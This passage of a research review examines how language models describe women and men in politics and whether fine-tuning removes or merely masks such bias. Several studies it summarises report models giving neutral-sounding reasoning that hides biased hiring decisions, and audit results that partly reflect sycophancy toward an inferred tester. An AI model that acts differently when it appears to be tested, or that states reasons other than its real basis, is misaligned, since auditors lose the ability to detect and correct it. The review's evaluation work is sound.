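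The results also call for caution because Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the answers, was one of the ten models under test and had the largest gap in punitive words. A judge that is harsher on men may rate the same criticism as more severe when its target is a man. Pauli and colleagues' check of GPT-4o as a judge was reassuring, but it doesn't show how Gemini would behave.

This result is in the same direction as some of the research on voters, who forgave women more than men for scandals in the pooled media experiments. But a chatbot's user isn't a candidate, and a model may soften its criticism of a woman asking for advice while still describing a woman senator's misconduct bluntly.

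In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026 and among the newest in this literature. In one task, they gave the models short phrases in the style of a child's writing, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer.

The direction of the asymmetry in this task varied by model. Mistral Small 4 gave stereotypically masculine phrases to girls in about 39% of its answers, but feminine phrases to boys in only 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same tendency less reliably. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite tendency, giving feminine phrases to boys 25% of the time but never giving a masculine phrase to a girl. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Flash resembled Qwen3.6, and the other five models showed no significant difference.

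In the other task, the models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Seven of the ten models found at least one form of violence more acceptable against a man, and none found either more acceptable against a woman. The other three gave the same answer every time. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, while DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. The table shows the average ratings of four of the seven:

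| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a gender gap of more than 5 points for abuse. GPT-5.5's gap is mostly part of a broader one, as it objects far more to violence against women, whether torture or abuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treats torture of women and men alike, but changing "torture" to "abuse" lowers its rating by 5.5 points for a woman and not at all for a man. This difference fits a double standard numerically, but the model's torture ratings are at the top of the scale, so the scale could be too short to show a gender difference there.

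The scenario has little to do with elections, and it varies the gender of the victim rather than that of the person whose conduct the model judges. Bolzoni and Capraro also used only one wording, which they repeated 50 times for each condition. The repeats show that a model responds consistently to that wording, but another wording might give a different result.

The most useful finding for an auditor of candidate descriptions is that models differ. The same company released Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 four months apart, yet one has a gap of 5.5 points for abuse and the other a gap of 0.3, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. Refusals also differed by gender. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of 50 times when asked about abusing a woman and never when asked about abusing a man.

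### Deciding who won a debate

No published study appears to have swapped the speakers' genders in a political debate and asked a model who won. The nearest is probably *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which assigned genders to model-generated Republicans and Democrats and had them debate each other. In one comparison, on climate change, a female Republican moved further left when most of the other debaters were male. The study measured how the debaters' positions shifted, and no judge evaluated how well they argued.

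The evidence on how models judge debates in general is better, although it is old. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick the winners of written debates from debate.org. GPT-4 agreed with the audience's vote in 86% of debates and GPT-3.5 in 82%. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and agreed with the audience in 77% and 79% of them. Even these early models were good at predicting an audience's verdict, so they could also reproduce an audience's prejudices.

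Both models favoured the side that spoke last. Liu and colleagues measured this on a set of debates in which each side spoke last equally often and won equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 gave the win to the last speaker in about 64% of the debates. It also favoured the label "B" over "A", and whichever side the question listed second.

An auditor could easily mistake an order effect of this size for a gender effect. Suppose the auditor uses real debates, and women happen to have spoken last in 60% of them. A judge with GPT-3.5's preference for the last speaker and no gender bias would give women 52.7% of the wins and men 47.3%, a gap of more than 5 points caused entirely by speaking order.

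The auditor has to run each debate in both orders rather than correct for a known order preference, because the direction of the preference varies. The models Rozado tested preferred the résumé listed first, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the last speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), where models debated each other to reach a joint answer, the strongest model had 21 points more influence on the outcome when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

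## Whether these audits measure a double standard

Researchers have counted adjectives beside politicians' names, compared summaries of care records and had models choose between job applicants. They tend to call any difference they find "gender bias". Such a result is evidence of a double standard only if the test could have detected one. Social scientists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

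*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied the idea to research on fair algorithms. Researchers can't observe a construct, such as a patient's need for care, directly, so they have to infer it from something they can observe. A poor stand-in can do damage. For example, American care programmes picked patients for extra help using software that treated the expected cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs reflected their needs less accurately than white patients' costs did. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

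Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and treat it as a matter of degree, so a test can be strong on one aspect and weak on another. Five checks adapted from their list matter most here:

- Content: does the test vary both the candidate's gender and the candidate's behaviour?
- Convergence: do different tests of the same model agree?
- Discrimination: does the score respond to gender, or to something that goes with it, such as party, fame or age?
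- Realism: does the result predict what a voter would read?
- Consequence: would the difference change a reader's opinion?

### Gender crossed with behaviour

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. For the invented senator Ellen Marsh, they would look like this:

1. The broad idea is that a model is unfair to women candidates.
2. The precise definition is that refusing to compromise changes how favourable a woman's summary is and how favourable a man's is by different amounts.
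3. The instrument is a set of matched dossiers and a judge who scores the summaries from 0 to 100.
4. The measurement is a difference of 11 points.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers without giving them a precise definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

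Most of the gender audits also compare men and women at only one level of conduct, qualification or illness, or define bias as a difference in averages. Rickman didn't vary the illness, and Rozado didn't vary the applicants' qualifications. All the users in Si and colleagues' conflicts had done something questionable, so the results can't show whether the models judge men's misconduct more severely or are harsher on men whatever they have done. These designs can reveal an overall difference in how models treat men and women, but they can't establish a double standard.

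Three audits come closer to measuring a double standard. Guilbeault's résumé study compared older and younger women and men. Bolzoni and Capraro varied both the victim's gender and the kind of violence. Hung and colleagues combined a candidate's gender with family, but did not publish the estimates for women and men.

Poor definitions are common in tests of language models generally. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 on all kinds of abilities, so the percentages may not hold for gender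 audits.

### Agreement between tests

Audits of the same model often produce conflicting results. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* found that the speaker's gender label barely affected GPT-4o's vote predictions, but GPT-4o favoured women in Rozado's hiring experiment. Rickman's results for Llama 3 also conflict with Wan and Chang's.

These disagreements don't prove that any of the tests is faulty. Wallach and colleagues point out that when two tests use different definitions, their results may differ because of the definitions or the instruments. Predicting a vote and choosing an employee are different tasks, and a model can treat women and men alike in one but not the other. Even when Rozado tested the same models with résumés in pairs and one at a time, the results differed. The conclusion that a model favours women is therefore too broad unless it names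 the task.

Properly checking whether these audits measure a double standard would require running two tests for it on the same model, and nobody appears to have done this with candidate descriptions.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Several such systems use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so their scores would probably agree despite this shared flaw. Model judges that share a bias would probably agree for the same reason. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to model judges.

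### Party, fame, age and the person asking

Audits of real politicians are the worst at separating the effect of gender from the effects of other traits. The women and men in *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* also differed in fame, age and party. Cen and colleagues' comparison of Harris, Trump and Biden has the same problem, and it covers only three people.

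Swapping the gender label on the same text is much better than comparing texts by women and men. The models in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* predicted the votes of left-wing and centrist groups more accurately than those of other groups. If the study had compared speeches by real women and men, any difference in their parties could have looked like an effect of gender. It avoided this by relabelling each speech, which kept the party the same.

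Even then, the name may matter. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) includes a test that changes only the pronouns used for a person named Alex Wilson. The same design would suit a candidate audit that varies only pronouns.

A scoring rule can produce a gender gap without using gender. *Hidden Distances* (2026) studied software that matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to policy questions. Men chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" in 42.7% of their answers and women in 40.6%. Changing how far apart the software placed strong and moderate answers changed the number of matches by up to 2% for women and about 1.5% for men. A language model that rated candidates lower for strong opinions could likewise seem biased against men in an audit of real candidates.

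Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied only who the asker claimed to be. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure how models accommodate the person who seems to be testing them. Similarly, a prompt that looks like a test for sexism might get a more careful answer than a voter's question would, which is a good reason to write audit prompts the way voters write.

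### The user's gender and the candidate's party

A chatbot's answer to a voter's question about Ellen Marsh could depend on the voter's gender as well as Marsh's. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) tests whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's name, which ChatGPT can store in its memory. The paper distinguishes fairness to the user from fairness to third parties, such as job candidates whom someone is evaluating. It argues that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

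That is a sensible priority for a general chatbot, but questions about candidates are nearly always about someone other than the user. A model could give identical answers to users named Laura and Mark, yet describe a candidate named Ellen more harshly than one named Alan in both. Si and colleagues' results have the same limitation.

Tests of political even-handedness can miss a gender double standard. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether six models treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. If a model's summaries averaged 60 points for men and 55 for women in both parties, the model would be even-handed between the parties despite the 5-point gender gap.

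Claude scored the answers in Anthropic's test, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as the judge on 250 prompts. The two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In a candidate audit, a judge that looked only at tone could likewise miss the difference between a real assessment of Alan and a polite paragraph about Ellen that avoided the question.

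### Trick tests and realistic tasks

The study of politicians' names had models fill in a blank, a task voters don't do. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) looked at whether contrived prompts like this, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in more realistic tasks. In one, the model reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to work out who "he" is. The researchers then changed "he" to "she" and checked whether the model became less likely to pick the physician.

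For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users and exercises for English learners. Each text was about someone in a given occupation, and the researchers counted how often each model made that person a man or a woman. They used three measures of bias, including how closely the choices followed occupational stereotypes.

Using the trick tests to pick the least biased model worked no better than chance. The medium-sized of the three Llama 2 models looked least biased on all three measures in the trick tests, but it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. A model picked at random would be least biased in three of the nine on average. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so even a fair test of bedtime stories is little guide to bias in the English exercises.

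These models are obsolete, and the researchers measured which gender a model assigns to a character, not how it describes a candidate whose gender is already given. They also wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that puts "fragile" beside a woman's name in a fill-in-the-blank test will also write harsher summaries of female candidates, and to be cautious about applying Rickman's findings on care summaries to politics.

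### Effects on readers

None of the audits tested whether a model's wording changed a voter's opinion of a candidate. The media experiments that Rohrbach and colleagues pooled suggest which differences might matter, but they can't be used to estimate how much, because they compared reactions to women and men under the same kind of coverage. A biased model would give women and men different coverage.

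An experiment could measure the effect directly. The auditor would take summaries that a model wrote for Ellen and for Alan, and show each one to some readers under Ellen's name and to others under Alan's, with matching pronouns. There are three results to look for:

- If readers rate the text written for Ellen lower under either name, the model's wording is doing the harm.
- If the ratings depend only on the name, the gap comes from the readers.
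- If the text written for Ellen lowers ratings only when it carries her name, the wording is triggering the readers' own double standard. Praise for warmth might do this.

Jacobs and Wallach use "consequence" more broadly, to include what happens when people start using a measurement. They cite school districts that judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which encouraged teaching to the test. Developers could respond similarly to a gender audit. If the audit penalised every difference between Ellen's and Alan's summaries, the easiest way to pass would be to leave out anything related to gender, even when it was true and relevant.

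### Choosing a baseline

A difference between two descriptions counts as bias only by comparison with how the model should have answered. There are at least four possible baselines:

- Equal treatment: the model should describe the same record in the same way for a woman and a man.
- Voters' behaviour: the candidate's gender should affect the model's judgement as much as it affects voters'.
- Human writing: the model should describe women and men as journalists and biographers do.
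- Facts: each description should match what is true of that candidate.

Jacobs and Wallach use the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to show how a disagreement about baselines can look like a disagreement about numbers. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company replied that Black and white defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. A system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the two groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about values.

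The four baselines can also conflict over a single sentence. Suppose Ellen and Alan Marsh are running for governor of a state that has never had a woman in the job. A voter asks a language model for a short biography of each, and Ellen's mentions that she would be the state's first woman governor.

| Baseline | Is the sentence biased? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Yes | Alan's biography has nothing equivalent |
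| Voters' behaviour | It depends | The sentence might affect readers more than Ellen's gender already does |
| Human writing | No | Journalists mention women's gender more often than men's |
| Facts | No | The statement is true of Ellen and would be false of Alan |

Leaving the sentence out would satisfy equal treatment, but a voter could reasonably complain that the biography had omitted something important.

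Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have a correct answer that distinguishes between groups. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search by religion. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on the new measures.

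Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models worse at noticing real differences. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but once told to be unbiased, they answered that neither women nor men were. A model given similar instructions might leave out or even deny that Ellen would be the first woman governor.

The models may be able to notice such differences but fail to do so by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models treat groups the same because it is simpler. The researchers had ten models decide whether a group difference mattered before answering the question. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Voters won't write two-step prompts, though, so an audit should measure what the model does without one.

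Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Anyone can check whether a candidate "would be the first woman governor", but that fact doesn't settle whether her election would be "a long-overdue milestone", which is a value judgement.

Their scoring method would work for candidates too. Suppose an auditor writes 100 dossiers in which the candidate would be the first woman in the office and 100 in which she wouldn't. If the model describes her as the first woman in 80 of the former and 10 of the latter, it has mentioned 80% of the real firsts, and 89% of its claims (80 of 90) are correct. A matched-prompt audit can't measure either rate because its prompts leave such facts out.

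The auditor could then test other kinds of firsts, such as Alan being the first governor from the state's rural north. Suppose the model mentioned Ellen's first far more often than Alan's. Some people would call that a double standard about milestones, others would say that a first for women is bigger news, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Equal treatment is the right baseline for most of an audit. When two candidates' records are identical and gender has no bearing on any fact in them, gender can't justify calling Ellen "difficult" and Alan "principled". Where gender does change what is true, accuracy should come before equal treatment. Voters' behaviour and human writing can help explain why a model describes men and women differently, but they are poor standards of fairness because a model could match either by copying a prejudice.

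### Recall of published experiments

Another problem with comparing models with voters is that the training data may include the published results of experiments such as Ono and Burden's. A model given a similar table of candidates could reproduce the published pattern, and so appear to respond as voters do, without being able to predict how voters would react to anything new.

Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found as an upper bound on how well models simulate voters. Their negative results are more convincing because the models often got the size of the effects wrong even though recall should have pushed them towards the human answers.

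They suggest running a simulated experiment alongside a new one on people, before the results are public. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private and checking whether a test's source material was likely to be in the training data.

Recall could also hide a double standard. A model might have learned that voters in recent experiments don't penalise women on average, and choose between candidates accordingly when it sees a table like the ones in those experiments. It could still write harsher summaries of assertive women, because it has no published result to recall when it summarises an invented senator.

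### The audits graded

The grades below show how well each audit supports a claim about double standards in candidate descriptions. Most of these studies had other aims, and Wallach and colleagues stress that a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. A "mixed" grade for convergence means that another test of at least one of the same models gave a different result.

| Audit | Content | Convergence | Discrimination | Realism | Consequence |
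|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* | No | Untested | No | No | Untested |
| Wan and Chang, biographies and reviews | No | Mixed | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Rickman, care summaries | No | Mixed | Yes | Partly | Untested |
| Guilbeault, résumés | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Hung and colleagues, simulated voters | Partly | Untested | Partly | No | Untested |
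| *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, swapped labels | No | Mixed | Yes | No | Untested |
| Cen and colleagues, real candidates | No | Untested | No | Partly | Untested |
| Rozado, hiring choices | No | Mixed | Yes | No | Untested |
| Si and colleagues, misconduct | No | Partly | Partly | No | Untested |
| Bolzoni and Capraro, violence | Partly | Untested | Partly | No | Untested |

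## Whether fine-tuning removes the asymmetry or hides it

Suppose a developer finds the double standard in the Marsh summaries, where refusing to compromise lowers Ellen's score by 8 points and raises Alan's by 3. The developer fine-tunes the model on matched dossiers until refusing changes both scores by the same amount, and a repeat audit finds no double standard. Fine-tuning may have removed the double standard entirely, or it may have removed it only from summaries, so that it still affects the model's answer when a voter asks who won a debate.

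Nobody appears to have tried fine-tuning a model to remove the asymmetry from its descriptions of candidates. The evidence comes from attempts to correct other gender biases, mostly stereotypes and differences in level between genders. In one good test, the correction carried over to realistic new material, but many corrections improved only the measure the researchers were targeting.

### What removal and masking predict

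A repair removes a double standard if gender no longer changes how the model judges the behaviour, whatever the task. It masks the double standard if the model still judges the behaviour differently but the difference no longer shows in the situations that the repair covered. These two possibilities predict different results in three places:

- **New tasks.** After removal, debate verdicts and biographies should be as even-handed as summaries. After masking, the gap should reappear in tasks that don't resemble the training examples.
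- **Internal activations**, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. After removal, the refusals should affect the model's internal assessment of Ellen and Alan equally. After masking, they should still affect it unequally, even though the summaries match.
- **Further training.** After removal, training the model on unrelated material shouldn't bring the double standard back. After masking, a little of this training might be enough.

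Evidence of a double standard inside a model would be an unequal response to the same behaviour from men and women. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can often detect a person's gender from them, but that isn't proof of bias. The model needs this information to write "she" when referring to Ellen, and to mention that she would be the state's first woman governor.

### How the main repairs work

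Training on gender-swapped pairs is the most direct repair. The developer takes dossiers with good summaries, copies each with the names and pronouns swapped, and trains the model on both versions. Since the two summaries differ only in those words, gender never helps the model predict the rest. To correct a double standard about refusals, the dossiers need to include candidates of both genders with refusals and without. Otherwise the training might close the average gap between genders but leave the double standard in place.

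Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In one of their examples, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. Nothing in the text settles it, so the preferred answer is "Not answerable" and the rejected answer is one of the teachers. For each such pair, training reduces this loss:

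loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂) ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison counts. Before training, the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

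The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probabilities of the model's answers. A model could therefore reduce it either by removing a bias or by masking the bias in its answers while still assessing candidates the same way internally.

Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, can do either kind of training with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the model's original weights (its adjustable numbers) and trains a small correction to some of them. A 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 correction is the product of two thin tables with 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many.

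An instruction in the prompt, such as "Disregard any gender bias you have", doesn't change the model's weights, and it is the only one of these fixes that a voter could try.

Developers can also edit the activations while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this in four steps at each layer of the model:

1. They ran texts about men and texts about women through the model and averaged the activations for each group.
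2. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled each number by how much it normally varies, and so obtained a "gender direction".
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processed a new text, they moved its activations to the midpoint along the gender direction and left everything else as it was.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, worked at the smaller scale of individual neurons. They looked for neurons that pushed a model towards "woman" after "The nurse is a" and towards "man" after "The guard is a". They picked 50 of 150 promising neurons to edit, checking how each affected arithmetic as well as gender bias.

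### Evidence that repairs hide bias

The classic demonstration of masking concerns word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far it lay along the line from "she" to "he". They then removed that component from words such as "nurse", which reduced the measured bias of those words to zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender pattern remained in word embeddings after the repair. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias before the repair and the 500 with the strongest female bias, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. Sorting the repaired embeddings of these words into two clusters, without gender labels, reproduced the original split with 92.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 85.6% for embeddings that other researchers had trained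 from scratch to be neutral. A classifier trained on 1,000 words could also predict the former bias of 4,000 others, with 89% accuracy for the repaired embeddings and 97% for those trained to be neutral.

The stereotype survived because "nurse", though no longer closer to "she" than to "he", was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Fine-tuning a chatbot could have a similar result. If the developer penalised the word "difficult" in summaries of Ellen's record, the model might switch to "combative", and a developer who counted only "difficult" would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

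Modern chatbots show a comparable mismatch between direct and indirect tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. Their version gives a model two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words to assign to them, such as "professional" and "kitchen". According to the summary in *Could you be wrong* (2025), most current models passed direct tests of bias but still assigned the words in stereotyped ways. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

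These results are consistent with masking, but they have another explanation. A word-association task practically prompts a model for stereotypes, and a model can know that people link women with kitchens without judging Ellen's record more harshly. *Could you be wrong* reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when challenged. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduces the bias in such tests, though only selectively. So the associations show that the model still has stereotypes that could produce a double standard, but not that it uses them to judge candidates.

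*Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the smallest Llama 3.2 model before and after fine-tuning, using a test that scores how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A score of 50 is neutral. On gender, the model scored 71.8 after its initial training and 69.2 after Meta fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The usual fine-tuning therefore neither removed this model's gender stereotypes nor hid them from the test.

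### Gender information inside repaired models

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how debiasing changes what a model stores about gender. Using a collection of about 396,000 biographies, they trained probes to predict a person's gender from the model's activations and scored how easily the probes learned to do this. Higher scores mean the probe needed less information to learn the task.

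Swapping genders worked best during the model's original training. In the language model BERT-large, this cut the score in the final layer from 23.1 to 12.0, while swapping after the original training cut it only to 20.3.

Other repairs improved a model's outputs without reducing the gender information inside it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave a smaller BERT model extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model as it learns. Its scores on two stereotyping tests improved slightly, but gender became a little easier to read from its final layer (24.6, up from 23.5).

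A model that reads a biography has good reasons to register the person's gender, so still being able to read gender from its activations doesn't show that this repair masked a bias. Nor does difficulty reading gender show that a bias is gone. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models to predict people's occupations, with no attempt at fairness, gender became much harder to read. They suggest that the bias in such systems may be in the final component, which turns the activations into a decision. Probing for gender alone therefore can't show whether a repair has worked. All of their models were of an older type that analyses text but doesn't write it, so the numbers may not apply to chatbots.

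### *Redirected, Not Removed*

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case that fine-tuning hides bias. The six researchers work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and gender. Some tasks were obvious tests of bias, such as choosing which of two people should get a privilege, while others were less obvious, such as completing a sentence. They conclude that safety fine-tuning teaches models to resist stereotypes in the obvious tests, but that the stereotypes persist elsewhere.

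Their own figures support this only in part. The stereotype score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, with 0.5 as neutral:

| Model | Obvious tests, all nine biases | Less obvious tests, all nine biases | Gender only, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Grok-4.1, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
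| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Four of the seven models stereotyped more in the obvious tests, the opposite of the headline finding. One of them is GPT-5.4-mini, which Kumar and colleagues present as their sharpest example. It chose the stereotyped option in 100% of its scored decisions but only 57% of its sentence completions.

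Kumar and colleagues argue that the model suppresses bias by refusing, and the score leaves refusals out. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decision prompts. But the score of 1.00 is based on 1,227 answers to 2,478 prompts, so refusals account for only about half of the missing answers. If none of the missing answers was stereotyped, the true share would be about 50%, slightly below the share for sentence completion. The decision prompts can therefore show either more or less stereotyping than sentence completion, depending on how one counts the missing answers.

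The models' average score for gender alone was 0.65. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against stereotypes, and both versions of Grok-4.1 leaned heavily towards them. The gender prompts also covered trans and non-binary people, so the scores don't compare only women and men. Kumar and colleagues don't break the gender scores down by task, so nobody can check whether the headline finding holds for gender. They also didn't compare any model with its earlier version.

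One of their results is relevant to candidates. When asked to match a description to a type of person, the models refused 3.7% of the gender prompts with negative descriptions and 0.3% of those with positive ones. Both rates are low, but the difference suggests that safety training targets insults more than compliments. Fine-tuning with the same focus might stop a model from calling Ellen "shrill" but not from calling her "a compassionate voice for families".

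### Evidence that repairs work

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tested whether gender-swapped training removes gender bias. They gave models 1,000 descriptions of people in everyday scenes, each in a male and a female version, and asked which of 26 emotions the person felt. They then trained Mistral 7B, using low-rank fine-tuning, on 100 other scenes with the same emotions as the correct answer for both genders. Afterwards, the model's answers for women and men did not differ significantly on any of the 26 emotions.

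There was little to repair, however. Before the training, only one emotion, pleasure, differed significantly, and 26 tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive by chance. The evaluation also used the same task as the training, so the result can't show whether the training removed the asymmetry or hid it.

Prompting worked no better than not intervening. The gender difference in pleasure remained when the model was told to disregard gender bias. Adding two examples to the prompt in which a man and a woman felt the same emotions produced significant gender differences in five emotions.

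A further experiment by Herbert and colleagues shows a problem with equal treatment as a goal. They trained one copy of the model only on scenes with women and another only on scenes with men, then gave both copies 1,000 gender-neutral descriptions. The copy trained on women detected suffering 79 times, and the copy trained on men 20 times. The copies differed significantly on about half of the 26 emotions, though the two sets of training scenes were different, which may explain some of these differences. Each copy might well treat men and women alike and still apply the standard it learned for one gender to everybody. In the same way, a repaired model could penalise both Marshes by 8 points for refusing to compromise, or reward both by 3.

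Karvonen and Marks provide much stronger evidence, because they tested their fix on material unlike the data used to develop it. They had models decide which job applicants to interview, with instructions in the prompt not to discriminate. The instructions seemed to work in simple prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones. They justified these decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading their written reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

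Editing the internal directions reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to an applicant's race was the name of a college. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a broad test of knowledge, and the Gemma-3 models lost between 1 and 3.7 points.

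This is the best evidence that a repair can work beyond the task it was built on, though it concerns a level gap and a yes-or-no outcome. The edit also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the bias presumably returns when someone switches it off. The edit might also be too blunt for candidate summaries. A model whose activations sit halfway between "man" and "woman" could get pronouns wrong or fail to mention that Ellen would be the first woman governor, and a yes-or-no test wouldn't reveal that.

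### Low-rank fine-tuning on European Parliament speeches

The only attempt to fix the asymmetry using politicians' own words failed. Yang and colleagues found that their models tended to attribute women's speeches to men, so they fine-tuned two of them on 5,000 speeches labelled with the speaker's gender. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the model identifies most of the women's speeches and is usually right when it labels a speech "female".

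| Model | F1 for women, before | F1 for women, after | F1 for men, before | F1 for men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 37.2 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral Large | 44.9 | 32.1 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

Fine-tuning barely changed overall accuracy, which rose by 0.7 points for Llama and fell by 1.8 for Mistral. It mostly made both models predict "male" more often.

Yang and colleagues' result leaves open whether low-rank fine-tuning can repair a gender bias. They rewarded correct guesses and included no swapped pairs, so nothing in the training pushed the models to treat women and men alike. Herbert and colleagues used the same technique with swapped pairs and got the opposite result, though on an easier problem. The training data seems to matter more than the method of adjusting the weights.

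### Overcorrection

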